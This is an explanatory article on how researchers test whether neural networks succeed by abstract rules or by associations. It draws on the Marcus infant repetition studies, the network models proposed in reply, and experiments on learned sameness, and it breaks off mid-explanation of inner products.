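# Explaining neural network success by non-symbolic mechanisms: how associative explanations are tested against rule-based ones

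## What separates a rule from an association

A neural network is a program that learns a skill from examples, whereas a conventional program follows steps that somebody wrote. Many of these skills can be described by a short rule, such as "copy the input" or "make the verb agree with its subject". An associative explanation of such a skill accounts for the network's success without the rule, by learned links between particular inputs, or similar ones, and particular outputs. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether networks can do more than associate, and language models that write essays and computer code have intensified the dispute without ending it. The answer matters to anyone who relies on a network, because an association may not carry over to untested inputs as a rule does.

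Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022), in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, gave the language model T5 a simple task. The input is a string of letters, and the correct output is 1 if any letter occurs more than once and 0 otherwise, so "a b a" gets 1 and "a b c" gets 0. Suppose a network labels every three-letter string over a ten-letter alphabet correctly. It could do this by comparing the items in each pair of positions and outputting 1 if any two match, whatever the letters are. It could also use 30 detectors, one for each of the ten letters in each of the three pairs of positions, such as *a* in first and second place, each with its own link to the output 1. The two mechanisms give identical answers on all 1,000 possible strings (280 with a repetition, 720 without), so their answers can differ only if an eleventh letter is added. Given "k b k", the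 comparing mechanism correctly outputs 1 without further training, while the other outputs 0 because it has no detector for *k*.

### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of units joined by weighted links. Each unit's activity depends on the sum of the activities reaching it, each multiplied by its link's weight. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the inputs produce the right outputs. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that this basic idea has not changed since the field began, although the networks' size, training data and design have. The units are arranged in layers, each of which uses the values computed by the previous one.

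Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. The network represents each token with an embedding, a list (vector) of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy case with two numbers per word. If *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], adding them gives [2.6, 1.5] for "dogs jump". But a sum is the same in any order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. To tell the two sentences apart, a network must also represent each word's role, the position it fills in the structure, such as subject or object.

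Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose central operation is attention. While the network processes one position in a text, attention assigns weights to other positions and brings in information from them. In the repetition task, attention could bring information about the first letter to the third letter's position.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token in a large body of text, and the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to bring each prediction closer to the token that actually follows. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, imagine a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which therefore continues "sleep" with "furiously". After enough further training on Wikipedia, it would continue with something like "peacefully". Fine-tuning then trains the network on a particular,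 narrower job, such as labelling letter strings. If a letter is absent from fine-tuning, the network still has an embedding for it from pretraining.

### Seven senses of "symbolic"

Researchers often frame the question about rules as whether networks are "symbolic". Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues found that the word had at least seven meanings in research on language processing. They also found that most of these meanings don't help decide whether a network is symbolic, because they refer to properties that non-symbolic systems can have and symbolic ones can lack.

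Three uses of the word "symbolic" do not separate rules from associations. The first calls a system symbolic if a human can read its representations, but associative models can also have features that people can interpret, and a symbolic computation can be too large for anyone to follow. The second refers to the manual programming of older AI, which describes where a computation came from rather than what kind it is. The third comes from the study of signs, where a symbol stands for something by convention or, more loosely, is anything that has a meaning. But a computer can copy and compare letters that mean nothing, as the repetition task requires.

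Discreteness does not separate rules from associations. The perceptron, a simple network from the 1950s, can work with discrete values without using symbols, and symbolic computation can run on continuous quantities. Success at symbolic mathematics, meaning equations with variables in them, does not settle the question either. When Lample and Charton trained a transformer on such equations in 2020, its inputs and outputs were symbolic, but its success did not show whether the computation between them also used symbols.

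Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues argue that generalization beyond the training data is not enough to distinguish rules from associations, because associations can also generalize to some inputs and along some dimensions. Generalization is still the most tempting criterion, since most experiments measure it.

The last of the seven criteria is a memory separate from the processor. In Alan Turing's abstract machine of the 1930s, a head moves along a tape, reading and writing marks, just as the processor in an ordinary computer reads and writes memory. Symbols, in this sense, are the units that a memory stores and a processor manipulates. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues keep this criterion because it is a definite property of how a system is built.

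They also require a system to use abstract rules, which are rules that refer to no particular input. This requirement matters more for experiments. In their example, a system's whole vocabulary is {a, b}. It might follow the instruction "map *a* to *a* and *b* to *b*", which names its inputs, or "map any input to itself", which names none. Both instructions produce the same behavior on this vocabulary, so testing the system's outputs for *a* and *b* can't separate them. Their behavior could differ if the vocabulary grew. They also differ inside the system, because the abstract rule uses one operation for both letters, while the other instruction uses a separate link for each. Damaging the link for *a* would then spoil the answer for *a* but not for *b*.

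Abstract rules depend on variable binding, which links a variable such as "the first item" to the item that currently fills it. The operation then applies to the variable, so "output the first item, then the first item again" yields "a a" if the first item is "a" and "k k" if it is "k".

A separate memory does not guarantee abstract rules, since a machine could use it to store only a list of letter pairs. But abstract rules may require a separate memory, according to an argument that Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues build from the work of the cognitive scientists Gallistel and King. If every part of a system depends on every other part, an input changes the whole system, and no component can hold a rule apart from the inputs it applies to. Gallistel and King concluded that neural networks cannot compute with symbols. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, because a division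 between memory and processor might emerge during training, and only experiments can show whether it does. Newer evidence supports their caution. McCoy and colleagues edited the internal vectors of a language model, GPT-OSS, to change which word filled a role or which role a word filled. The model's output changed as it should about 90 percent of the time, which would be surprising if everything in the model were thoroughly entangled.

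Behavior can fit a rule without being produced by it. Planets move as Newton's laws describe, but they do not use a representation of those laws. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, use this old example to argue that a system follows a rule only if a representation of the rule affects what it does. Their companion paper, *Understanding "Rules"* (1998), describes two drivers who stop at a red light. One knows the traffic regulations, while the other has never heard of them and stops to admire the color. An observer would see the same behavior from both.

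Hahn and Chater also distinguish rules from their main rival, similarity to stored cases, by how a system matches a new item to what it has stored. Suppose the item is large, brown and furry, has teeth and barks. A rule such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" is more abstract than the item, since it omits size and color, and the match is strict because the condition either holds or does not. A system that works by similarity finds the past animal that most resembles this one and copies its label. The stored case is as detailed as the new one, and the match is a matter of degree. Hahn and Chater call a third possibility, strict matching to fully detailed stored cases, a memory bank. It answers correctly for every case it holds and gives no answer for any other.

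### Three kinds of association

Gottlieb and colleagues define an association as a stored link by which one mental state activates another directly, with no formal rule in between. They argue that language models, if they think at all, think only by association, because developers change a model's transitions much as conditioning changes an animal's. Their thesis is about minds, but for a network the definition can be stated in terms of inputs and outputs alone. Three kinds of link are common enough to need separate names.

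Suppose that in the fine-tuning data for the repetition task, every string with a repetition uses the letters *a* to *j* and every string without one uses *k* to *t*. A network can label all of this data correctly by associating the first ten letters with 1 and the other ten with 0, without comparing any two letters.

An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. If "dogs bark" is more frequent in its training text than "dogs barks", the model will predict the correct verb form without representing "dogs" as the subject. It does poorly on unfamiliar combinations. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) gives the example of a bigram model, which uses pairs of words and could do nothing with "simony blurk" if that phrase had never occurred in its data.

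An association based on **resemblance between embeddings** does extend to new inputs. Suppose the embedding of *a* is [0.9, 0.1], and training produces a unit that subtracts the second number from the first and assigns class 1 if the result is positive. For *a* the result is 0.8. The letter *k* was absent from the training but has the embedding [0.7, 0.2], so its result is 0.5 and it is also assigned to class 1. The network appears to have disregarded which letter it was given. But if the embedding of *k* had been [0.2, 0.7], the result would have been −0.5 and the answer would have changed, whereas an abstract rule applies to every letter alike. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues regard such resemblance as the most obvious way for today's networks to imitate abstract rules.

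The English past tense shows how far resemblance can replace rules. A speaker might form it with a rule, "add *-ed*", plus smaller rules for irregular families such as *sing* and *ring*. Hahn and Chater describe an alternative without rules, which inflects each new word like the known word that sounds most similar. It would give an invented verb like *spling* the pattern of *sing*. This might work as well as the rules, because words that sound alike tend to form the past tense the same way, and both methods exploit that regularity.

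There is a trap in this notion of resemblance, which Hahn and Chater set out formally. Take any rule R and define the dissimilarity D of two inputs by

D(x, y) = 0 if R(x) = R(y), and D(x, y) = 1 otherwise.

Any rule can be redescribed as a case of similarity if two inputs count as similar exactly when the rule gives them the same output. Any procedure for measuring similarity is also a kind of rule. One way to keep the distinction is to count only comparisons that the system actually makes between representations it has. For a neural network, an explanation based on similarity must then rest on something a researcher can measure before knowing the network's answer, such as the distance between two embeddings, because similarity inferred from the answers cannot explain them.

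### From success to a rule

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) makes the classic argument from behavior to inner structure. English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", a property Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might know one sentence and not the other. They concluded that thoughts must be built from reusable parts, and that the architecture of the mind is therefore not a connectionist network, the usual term for a neural-network model of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two main replies. David Chalmers objected that the argument proves too much, because it would also deny systematicity to a network that implements a symbolic machine, and the brain is a network. Others, among them Kenneth Aizawa, answered that a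 programmer can write a symbolic system that handles one of the two sentences and not the other, so symbols alone do not explain systematicity either.

Studies of present-day networks mostly argue in the same direction, from what a model can do to what it must contain. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues lay out the steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Rule R describes task T.
2. Model M succeeds at T.
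3. M would fail at T if it had not internalized R.

Therefore, M has internalized R.

The first premise is usually easy to meet, since a sufficiently rich language can state any regularity as a rule. It can be challenged for natural language, though, and *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* presents many cases in which people themselves depart from the rules that linguists write down. The second premise can be checked by measurement. Both premises can be true of a planet, so they don't show that a system uses a rule. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, that the model would fail without the rule. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues complain that researchers have generally assumed this without evidence of how well a model lacking the rule would do. They attribute part of the problem to the word "knowledge". A model that does well on logic problems has logical knowledge in the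 sense of knowing how to solve them, but the claim that it knows the rules of logic also requires that nothing else could have produced its scores.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reviews evidence that neural networks can learn to judge whether two pairs of items show the same relation (both pairs match, or neither does). Some psychologists had wrongly held that this requires a symbolic architecture and that neural networks could not generalize properly on such tasks. Networks with standard training did generalize, provided that each input was a pattern spread over many units. Their success does not show that they merely associated, and the paper argues that one of them implements a recognizable algorithm for the task.

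An unintended rule can also produce right answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, where the solver infers a transformation of colored grids from a few examples. They asked for both the finished grid and the rule in words. OpenAI's o3, given the grids as numbers, scored 77.1 percent on the finished grids, while people working from images scored 73.0 percent. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the color in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to sort the least frequent values and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer, even though the numbers were arbitrary codes for colors and their order meant nothing. Across all the puzzles, the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

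The stated rules are only indirect evidence of what happened inside the models, though the grid agreed with the rule in over 90 percent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. Here a narrower rule replaced the intended one, so refuting the third premise does not by itself establish an association. With images, by contrast, accuracy never rose above 29.2 percent, yet a substantial share of the stated rules were the intended ones, so a model can find the right abstraction and still fail at the task.

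Griffiths and colleagues apply the argument to people. People combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce endless new sentences and learn from few examples, and psychologists long took these abilities as evidence of symbols in the mind. Modern networks do these things too. In one study, about 67 percent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. If networks manage this without symbols, the third premise is false, and the same behavior in people is no longer good evidence that human thought runs on symbols. But they may not manage it without symbols. McCoy and colleagues found that symbolic structures closely approximate the internal vectors of seven language models, and they conclude that networks realize symbols approximately. If they are right, the models are not a clear example of success without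 symbols. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this possibility, and McCoy is an author of both papers.

### A ratio in place of a premise

As it stands, the third premise is all or nothing: without the rule, the model fails. Experiments seldom support anything so strong, and a comparison of two probabilities serves better:

likelihood ratio = P(success given rule) / P(success given association)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds in favor of the rule after a success equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the success is evidence for neither explanation. The third premise is the extreme case where the lower probability is zero and one success is conclusive. The table uses invented figures for three versions of the repetition task. "Success" means a score above some agreed mark, and the prior odds are even.

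| Test | P(success given rule) | P(success given association) | Ratio | Probability of the rule after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same letters as in training | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 50% |
| New letters with similar embeddings | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 61% |
| Letters that make the association give the wrong answer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 95% |

The network that has the rule does equally well on all three tests. Only the column for association changes, and this changes how strongly the result supports the rule. A skeptic who initially gave the rule a 10 percent probability would raise it to only 68 percent after the network passed the last test.

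The ratio is harder to use than it looks in the table. "Association" covers many possible mechanisms, each with its own chance of success, and the ratio should use the chance for the best of them, which may be one that nobody has thought of. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues doubt that experiments on inputs and outputs alone can exclude them all. A learner may also combine rules and association. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum treats abstraction of rules and similarity to examples as special cases of a single kind of Bayesian learning, so a learner of that kind is neither purely rule-based nor purely associative.

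Repeating a test adds little evidence if the same mechanisms would pass both times. Suppose a rule has a 0.95 chance of passing each of two tests and an association has a 0.5 chance. Each success then favors the rule by a ratio of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. If the tests are independent, two successes give a ratio of 1.9 × 1.9, or about 3.6. But if any mechanism that passes the first test will also pass the second, because both use new letters whose embeddings lie close to the old ones, the second success adds nothing and the ratio stays at 1.9.

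## The dispute over repetition patterns in infants and networks

In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and three colleagues published one of the most influential tests with new items. They reported that seven-month-olds who had listened to a pattern of repeated syllables could recognize it in new syllables, while a standard neural network could not. They concluded that the infants had learned an abstract rule. Other researchers soon built networks that seemed to match the infants, and a long argument followed over whether those networks had learned by association or their designers had built the rule in.

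### What the infants heard

Sixteen infants listened to two minutes of synthesized speech consisting of three-syllable sentences. Some heard only ABA sentences, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and the others heard only ABB sentences, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na". Each group heard 16 different sentences, three times each. The test sentences, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", used only new syllables, and half followed each pattern. This is a zero-shot vocabulary test, in which the task stays the same but none of the test items occurred in training.

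A loudspeaker repeated one test sentence while a light flashed beside it, and the researchers timed how long the infant looked toward the light. They expected an infant who had learned the pattern to look longer when a sentence broke it. Fifteen of the 16 infants did. Across all 16, the average looking time was 9.0 seconds for sentences that broke the pattern and 6.3 seconds for those that kept it.

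*A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) describes simpler explanations that had to be excluded. The vocal cords vibrate for the consonants in "ga" and "wo" but not for those in "ti" and "fe", so an infant might have learned the sequence voiced, unvoiced, voiced. A second experiment removed this clue by using different syllables, and again 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the sentences that broke the pattern. A third compared ABB with AAB, which infants could not tell apart just by noticing a doubled syllable, since both contain one. All 16 infants told them apart. However, an infant could have passed all three experiments with a narrower rule than the intended one, by checking only whether the last two syllables matched, because they match in ABB but not in ABA or AAB.

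Marcus and colleagues argued that counts of which syllable follows which could not explain the result, because these counts are all zero for new syllables. They proposed that infants bind the three syllables of a sentence to variables X, Y and Z. The ABA rule is then "X equals Z", which applies equally to sentences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo".

The infant result now looks doubtful. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2023) closely repeated the experiment, using the original recordings with 96 infants in four laboratories, and did not find the effect. *ManyBabies 3* (2025) tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories. It found strong statistical evidence of no effect, and 30 of its 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning. A follow-up, *Brief Report*, tested 86 of these infants twice, six months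 apart, and again found no evidence of rule learning.

Infants may well be able to detect these patterns, since dozens of earlier studies reported success with similar tasks and other research has found that even newborns are sensitive to repetition. But the 1999 result is now weak evidence that babies learn an algebraic rule from two minutes of listening. The question about networks remains, because adults do carry patterns over to new vocabularies, as the psychologist Arthur Reber showed with artificial languages in the 1960s.

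### Why the standard network failed

Marcus and colleagues had tested a simple recurrent network, a design that Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990. It takes in one syllable at a time. At each step, it copies the activity of its hidden layer (the units between input and output) into an extra layer, which feeds back into the hidden layer at the next step as a form of memory. They trained the network to predict the next syllable, and it did well on the training sentences. But when sentences used new syllables, it could not distinguish those that kept the pattern from those that broke it.

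The way they represented the syllables goes a long way toward explaining this failure. In a localist code, every item has a unit of its own. With a vocabulary of three syllables, "ga" might be [1, 0, 0], "ti" [0, 1, 0] and "wo" [0, 0, 1]. The standard learning algorithm, backpropagation, changes the weight on an input link in proportion to the activity of the input unit:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × input activity

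If "wo" never occurs in training, its input unit always has activity 0, so the weights on that unit's links never change. At test, the network processes "wo" with its initial random weights. The output unit for "wo" is never the right answer in training, so the algorithm trains it to stay inactive, and the network will not predict "wo" later.

Describing syllables by their phonetic features helps only partly. Alhama and Zuidema illustrate this with three-feature items. If the training items are [1, 1, 1], [1, 0, 0] and [1, 0, 1], then [1, 1, 0] is a new combination of familiar values, and a network may handle it. But [0, 1, 0] has a 0 in the first position, which no training item had, and a standard network would never predict it. Marcus and colleagues also tried encoding syllables with six phonetic features, without success.

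In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020), Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues call a code featural if each number in it stands for one property that a person can interpret, such as "is voiced" or "is the syllable *ga*". They agree with Marcus that networks with localist codes cannot generalize to new items, and they give the argument about unchanged weights as a mathematical reason. But Marcus concluded from this failure that a network needs operations on variables, while Geiger and colleagues attribute the failure to the code.

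### What the rival networks had in advance

Negishi's 1999 reply to Marcus changed the network's input, representing syllables by real numbers for vowel height and for the place in the mouth where the consonant is formed. The network's predictions were then less accurate for sentences that broke the pattern, which could correspond to the infants looking longer when they heard such sentences.

Marcus objected that a unit with a continuous range of values can act as a variable. Suppose a link with weight 1 joins an input unit to an output unit. It passes on 0.2 as 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.8, and it will pass on 0.5 as 0.5 even if that value never occurred in training. Such a link amounts to the rule "map any input to itself". Alhama and Zuidema doubt that Negishi's network worked this way, because its hidden layer distorts values instead of copying them. Marcus's objection shows only that a network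 of this kind could contain a rule.

Seidenberg and Elman gave their network much more training. They first trained it on 120 syllables to report whether each syllable was the same as the one before. Then they trained it to distinguish ABA from ABB sentences, with examples of both and feedback on every answer. For sentences made of new syllables, the correct output was near 0 for ABA and near 1 for ABB. The network produced 0.004 for "ba po ba" and 0.008 for "ko ga ko", compared with 0.853 for "ba po po" and 0.622 for "ko ga ga".

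Marcus replied that Seidenberg and Elman had merely hidden the rule. The feedback came from a teacher that followed an abstract rule: for all syllables x and y, output 1 if x equals y and 0 otherwise. Marcus reasoned that because part of the system contained a rule, the whole system did. In *Networks are not 'hidden rules'* (1999), Seidenberg and Elman called this a non sequitur. Feedback determines which answers count as right, but the network may still reach them through statistical regularities in the sounds, which a rule would ignore.

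Seidenberg and Elman are right about the trained network, because the teacher takes no part in the test. The objection is stronger against their network as a model of infants. The infants heard only one of the two patterns and had no feedback, and it is unclear what in a baby's environment would mark pairs of syllables as same or different. Seidenberg and Elman wanted to show that the sounds contained enough information for the task, and did not offer the network as an account of how babies learn.

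In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks*, Altmann and Dienes (1999) gave their network no feedback about which sentences were correct. The network had separate input units for the new syllables and an additional layer between the input and hidden layers. After training, they froze the weights leading into the hidden layer, which presumably held what the network had learned about the pattern. The other weights could still change while the network processed each test sentence ten times, so it could learn to connect the new syllables to what it already knew. They trained eight networks on each pattern and found that the networks' predictions were significantly closer to the sentences that followed that pattern.

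Marcus admitted misdescribing an earlier version of this model but thought its design too artificial. The model needed an outside mechanism to freeze one set of weights and leave the others free, and it was hard to see what could do this in an infant's brain within a few minutes. The most informative part of the exchange is a new test that Marcus also reported in the published response.

Marcus trained the network on ABA sentences, then gave it "wo fe wo" until it had matched "wo" to an old syllable, say "ga", and "fe" to another, say "ti". He then presented either "fe wo fe" or "fe wo wo". The ABA rule predicts "fe wo fe", but the network's predictions fitted "fe wo wo" better, probably because "wo" had just been the third syllable. The network had apparently translated one vocabulary into another without learning that the first and third syllables must match. Because rule and association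 predict opposite results here, this small test is better evidence about the mechanism than the network's success on the original sentences. Marcus called the work preliminary and did not know whether infants would behave like the rule or like the network.

Christiansen and Curtin examined both the output and the internal activity of a network that had learned to find word boundaries in speech. They reported that its hidden layer responded differently to sentences that kept the pattern and sentences that broke it. But the layer had 80 units, and there were only four different test sentences. Even in three dimensions, a flat surface can separate four points into any two groups, unless all four lie in one plane. Marcus pointed out that in 80 dimensions a separation was almost certain to exist whatever the network had learned. He also asked for evidence that the internal difference affected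 the network's behavior, which is close to Hahn and Chater's condition for following a rule. The only such evidence was that the network found word boundaries slightly better in sentences that broke the pattern (80 percent of the time) than in sentences that kept it (75 percent).

### No agreement on what would count

Twenty years after the original experiment, Alhama and Zuidema compared the models and found that researchers had tested them in different ways. Negishi measured prediction errors, while Seidenberg and Elman measured the activity of a single unit. Others counted how many presentations a network needed to learn a sentence, or timed its response. Marcus and colleagues had reported that their own network could not distinguish the sentences, but they did not make clear how they judged its output.

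Whether a network succeeds can depend on how its output is measured. Altmann and Dienes's network succeeded by their own measure, but when Marcus scored it by its most active output unit, a common method, it wavered between ABA and ABB. Suppose, as an invented example, that the output units for "wo", "fe" and a pause have activities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 when the pattern calls for "wo". The output is closer to a pure "wo" than to a pure "fe", so the network seems to predict the right syllable. But its most active unit is the one for the pause, so its actual prediction is wrong.

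This dispute stemmed from a disagreement about what the infants had done. Their looking times showed at most that they could tell two kinds of sentence apart, not that an infant who heard "wo fe" would expect "wo" next. A network that predicts one pattern somewhat better than the other may therefore match the infants without having the rule. Marcus, however, required a model to capture a relation that holds for any syllable. Alhama and Zuidema recommend testing both whether a model distinguishes the patterns and whether it predicts the right syllable.

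In 1999 Shultz represented each syllable by a single number and reported that a network reproduced the infants' result. Vilcu and Hadley later found that the network failed with other syllables and with numbers outside its training range. Their earlier paper, *Generalization In Simple Recurrent Networks* (2001), had challenged Elman's claim that simple recurrent networks generalize to new syllables as the infants did. With only four test sentences, a network can get them all right through a lucky choice of sounds.

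One pair of simulations favored Marcus. Dominey and Ramus first tried a recurrent network with no special components, and it did not reproduce the infants' behavior. They then added a memory for the last five syllables and a component that checked whether the current syllable matched any of them. This version succeeded, but they had built the comparison of syllables into it. By 2019 nobody had shown to general satisfaction that an ordinary network could learn to make such a comparison.

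### Separate vocabularies without featural codes

Geiger and colleagues set out to show this. They adopted Marcus's strict standard, with no words shared between training and testing, but changed how items were encoded. Each item was a vector of random numbers, such as [0.31, −0.84]. No single number stands for a property or an item, and every unit is active for every item, so training changes all of the input weights. A new item therefore passes through weights that training has already adjusted.

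In some versions they pretrained the vectors. A separate network learned to answer up to ten yes-or-no questions about the items, comparable to "is it blue?" or "does it have four sides?", and the learning algorithm adjusted the vectors along with the weights. The adjusted vectors still looked like random numbers, but those for items with the same answer now had something in common. Neither kind of vector contained information about which items would later form matching pairs.

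The networks had three tasks. The simplest was to say whether two items were the same or different. In the sequence task, a network learned from ABA sequences alone. The most complex task was the relation-matching problem mentioned earlier, which uses pairs of pairs. It came from the psychologist David Premack, who had suggested that only language makes it possible. The correct answer is "yes" for "cup cup, key key" and for "cup key, hat dog", but "no" for "cup cup, key hat".

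| Task | Network | Training examples | Accuracy on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | One hidden layer | 1,000 or more | Nearly perfect |
| ABA sequences | Recurrent | Tens of thousands, from repeats of 380 sequences | High |
| Pairs of pairs | One hidden layer | Nearly 100,000 | Task solved |
| Pairs of pairs | Two hidden layers | Over 20,000, or over 10,000 with pretrained vectors | Best level reached |
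| Pairs of pairs | Same-or-different network, used three times | None on this task | Above chance |
| Pairs of pairs | Same-or-different network, used three times | Under 2,000 on this task | Nearly perfect |

Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether success was possible at all, so these results are for the best of many settings, averaged over 20 runs. Random vectors were enough for every task. Pretraining the vectors sped up learning on the same-or-different and pairs-of-pairs tasks, but not on ABA sequences.

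The sequence task is the closest to the infant experiment. A standard language model has one output unit for each vocabulary item, so it can never predict an item that was absent from training. Geiger and colleagues therefore had their network produce a vector, and counted the item with the nearest vector as its prediction. They gave the network a new item x, and it had to continue with any other item, then x again, then the end of the sequence. This goes further than the looking-time test because the network had to produce the repeated item.

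The network was slow to generalize. It was soon almost perfect on the 380 training sequences, but its accuracy on new items stayed far behind. The infants had heard 16 sentences three times each, though they also had seven months of experience with speech. Marcus's objection to Negishi could also apply here, because continuous output values allow a network to copy a vector it has never encountered. But the designers only made copying possible, and the network still had to learn when to copy and what to copy.

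For pairs of pairs, Geiger and colleagues built more of the solution into the network. They applied the network that had learned same or different to each pair, then applied the same weights a third time to the two internal results. They acknowledge that this arrangement presupposes the structure of the task instead of learning it. Without further training, its above-chance performance is also less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy was high when the right answer was "no" and low when it was "yes". The network with two hidden layers had no such help, so it is better evidence that training alone can produce the skill, though it needed many more examples.

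In all of these experiments an item had one fixed vector, so "same" meant identical numbers. But two recordings of a syllable are never identical. *Exploring Abstract Pattern Representation in The Brain and Non symbolic Neural Networks* (2023) therefore trained recurrent networks on cochleagrams, which represent sound roughly as the inner ear does. Some networks learned to identify particular three-syllable "words" and others to identify repetition patterns. Both developed internal representations that made it possible to classify the abstract patterns, even though the first group was not trained to identify them. However, as Marcus argued about Christiansen and Curtin, information that a researcher can find in a network may play no part in what the network does.

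### How exact is a learned "same"?

Geiger and colleagues also worked out by hand how a network with one hidden layer could judge sameness. For each position in the two vectors, one hidden unit computes the first number minus the second and another computes the reverse. Both output 0 if their result is negative. Together they give the absolute difference, and the network adds these up:

d(a, b) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

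The network answers "same" if d is below some threshold t. Suppose t is 0.2. For [0.9, 0.1] and [0.7, 0.2], d is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the network correctly answers "different". For [0.9, 0.1] and [0.9, 0.2], d is only 0.1, and the network wrongly answers "same". A lower threshold would correct this error, but for any t above zero, the network will get some closer pair wrong.

They prove that no choice of weights can avoid the problem, because a network's outputs change continuously with its inputs. If the "same" output is the higher of the two for the pair (x, x), it must also be the higher for (x, x + ε) when ε is small enough, even though x and x + ε differ. The only exception is to count an exact tie between the two outputs as "same", which allows a threshold of zero. For any finite set of items, though, the network can be made as accurate as desired. Later papers prove more general results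 about which networks generalize to unseen symbols.

This solution is hard to classify as either rule-based or associative. Like an abstract rule, it applies one operation to every pair and does not depend on any particular item. But the operation responds to the distance between vectors, so its rule is "call two items the same if they are close enough". The hand-built version shows only that such a mechanism is possible, not that the trained networks used it.

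### Pigeons, crows and slow learning

Geiger and colleagues see a similarity between their networks and animals. Pigeons, crows and baboons can learn to judge sameness and apply it to new items, but their success is a matter of degree. It depends on how varied the training items were, can take tens of thousands of trials, and remains imperfect. This is not obviously what we would expect if the animals had an all-or-nothing symbol for "same". Such a symbol would also make it hard to explain why bees learn some sameness tasks easily while apes and young children struggle with others. If every success proved that a learner had symbols, bees and newborns would have them too, and the differences in difficulty would still need an explanation.

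This is a convincing argument against treating every success as proof of symbols, but it is much weaker evidence that the successful animals and networks lack an abstract rule, because learners with rules can produce the same signs. Imperfect scores, for example, can come from a group in which only some learners have the rule. If 70 percent of a group of birds have it and always answer correctly, and the other 30 percent guess between two answers, the group will score 85 percent. A single learner can also be unsure which rule applies. Alhama and Zuidema describe a symbolic model by Frank and Tenenbaum that assigns probabilities to competing rules, so its preferences are graded even though each rule either fits a sentence or does not.

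Varied training would also help a learner that uses rules. If every training sentence began and ended with "ga", the narrow rule "ga, anything, ga" would fit as well as ABA, and only sentences that began and ended with other syllables could exclude it. Slow learning is not decisive either, because it shows how long a mechanism took to develop, not what kind it is. Graded and slow success is probably only slightly more likely without a rule than with one.

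Errors on nearly identical items would be more informative. A network that compares distances should label two different items "same" more often as their vectors get closer, while a rule that works on exact identities should make no such errors. Animals are poor subjects for this test because their senses may blur two similar pictures before any rule applies. Researchers know the exact vectors in a network and can move them closer together step by step.

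Geiger and colleagues believe that their networks contain no explicit symbols, but they concede that a defender of symbols could say the networks "have learned symbols". A network without built-in symbolic operations may still learn parts that play the same causal role as those operations, and related studies had found such parts in other trained networks. This possibility has since led researchers to look for the mechanism inside networks, including language models that solve ABA and ABB tasks.

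## How comparing vectors can stand in for a rule about sameness

A network that detects a repeated letter it never saw in training seems to be using a rule about letters in general, but it might instead be comparing vectors number by number. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues illustrate this with the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0). To check whether (0, 1) is identical to itself, a network can compare 0 with 0 and then 1 with 1. To check (1, 0), it makes the same two comparisons in the opposite order. A network that learned these comparisons from the first vector might therefore recognize a repetition of the second without a rule about "any letter". Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues say only that nobody has ruled out this mechanism for T5, and they do not claim to have found it there.

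In training on (0, 1), the network compares 0 with 0 only in the first place of the vector. It must also use this comparison in the second place, which ordinary networks may not do. Weyde and Kopparti (2018), in *Feed-Forward Neural Networks Need Inductive Bias to Learn Equality Relations*, trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units of the previous layer, on pairs of vectors made of 0s and 1s. On new pairs, the networks were right 37 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the vectors' length, while guessing would give 50 percent. For vectors of ten numbers, including every test vector in the training data as part of an unequal pair did not help. Weyde and Kopparti then added units to the hidden layer that compute the absolute difference |x − y| at each place. Accuracy rose to 100 percent at every length, because the network only had to learn how to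 add up the differences.

Comparing two vectors number by number therefore works as a test of sameness, but these small networks did not learn to do it. Geiger and colleagues succeeded in training fully connected networks to judge sameness, using random vectors and a wide search for good settings. Transformers have an advantage here because attention already compares vectors.

### Sameness as a table of products

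The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. In a localist code, a token's inner product with itself is 1 and its inner product with any other token is 0. Suppose the alphabet is *b*, *k* and *m*, with the codes [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1]. Writing the codes for the string "k b k" as three rows gives a matrix X. The matrix XXᵀ then contains the inner product of every position with every other:

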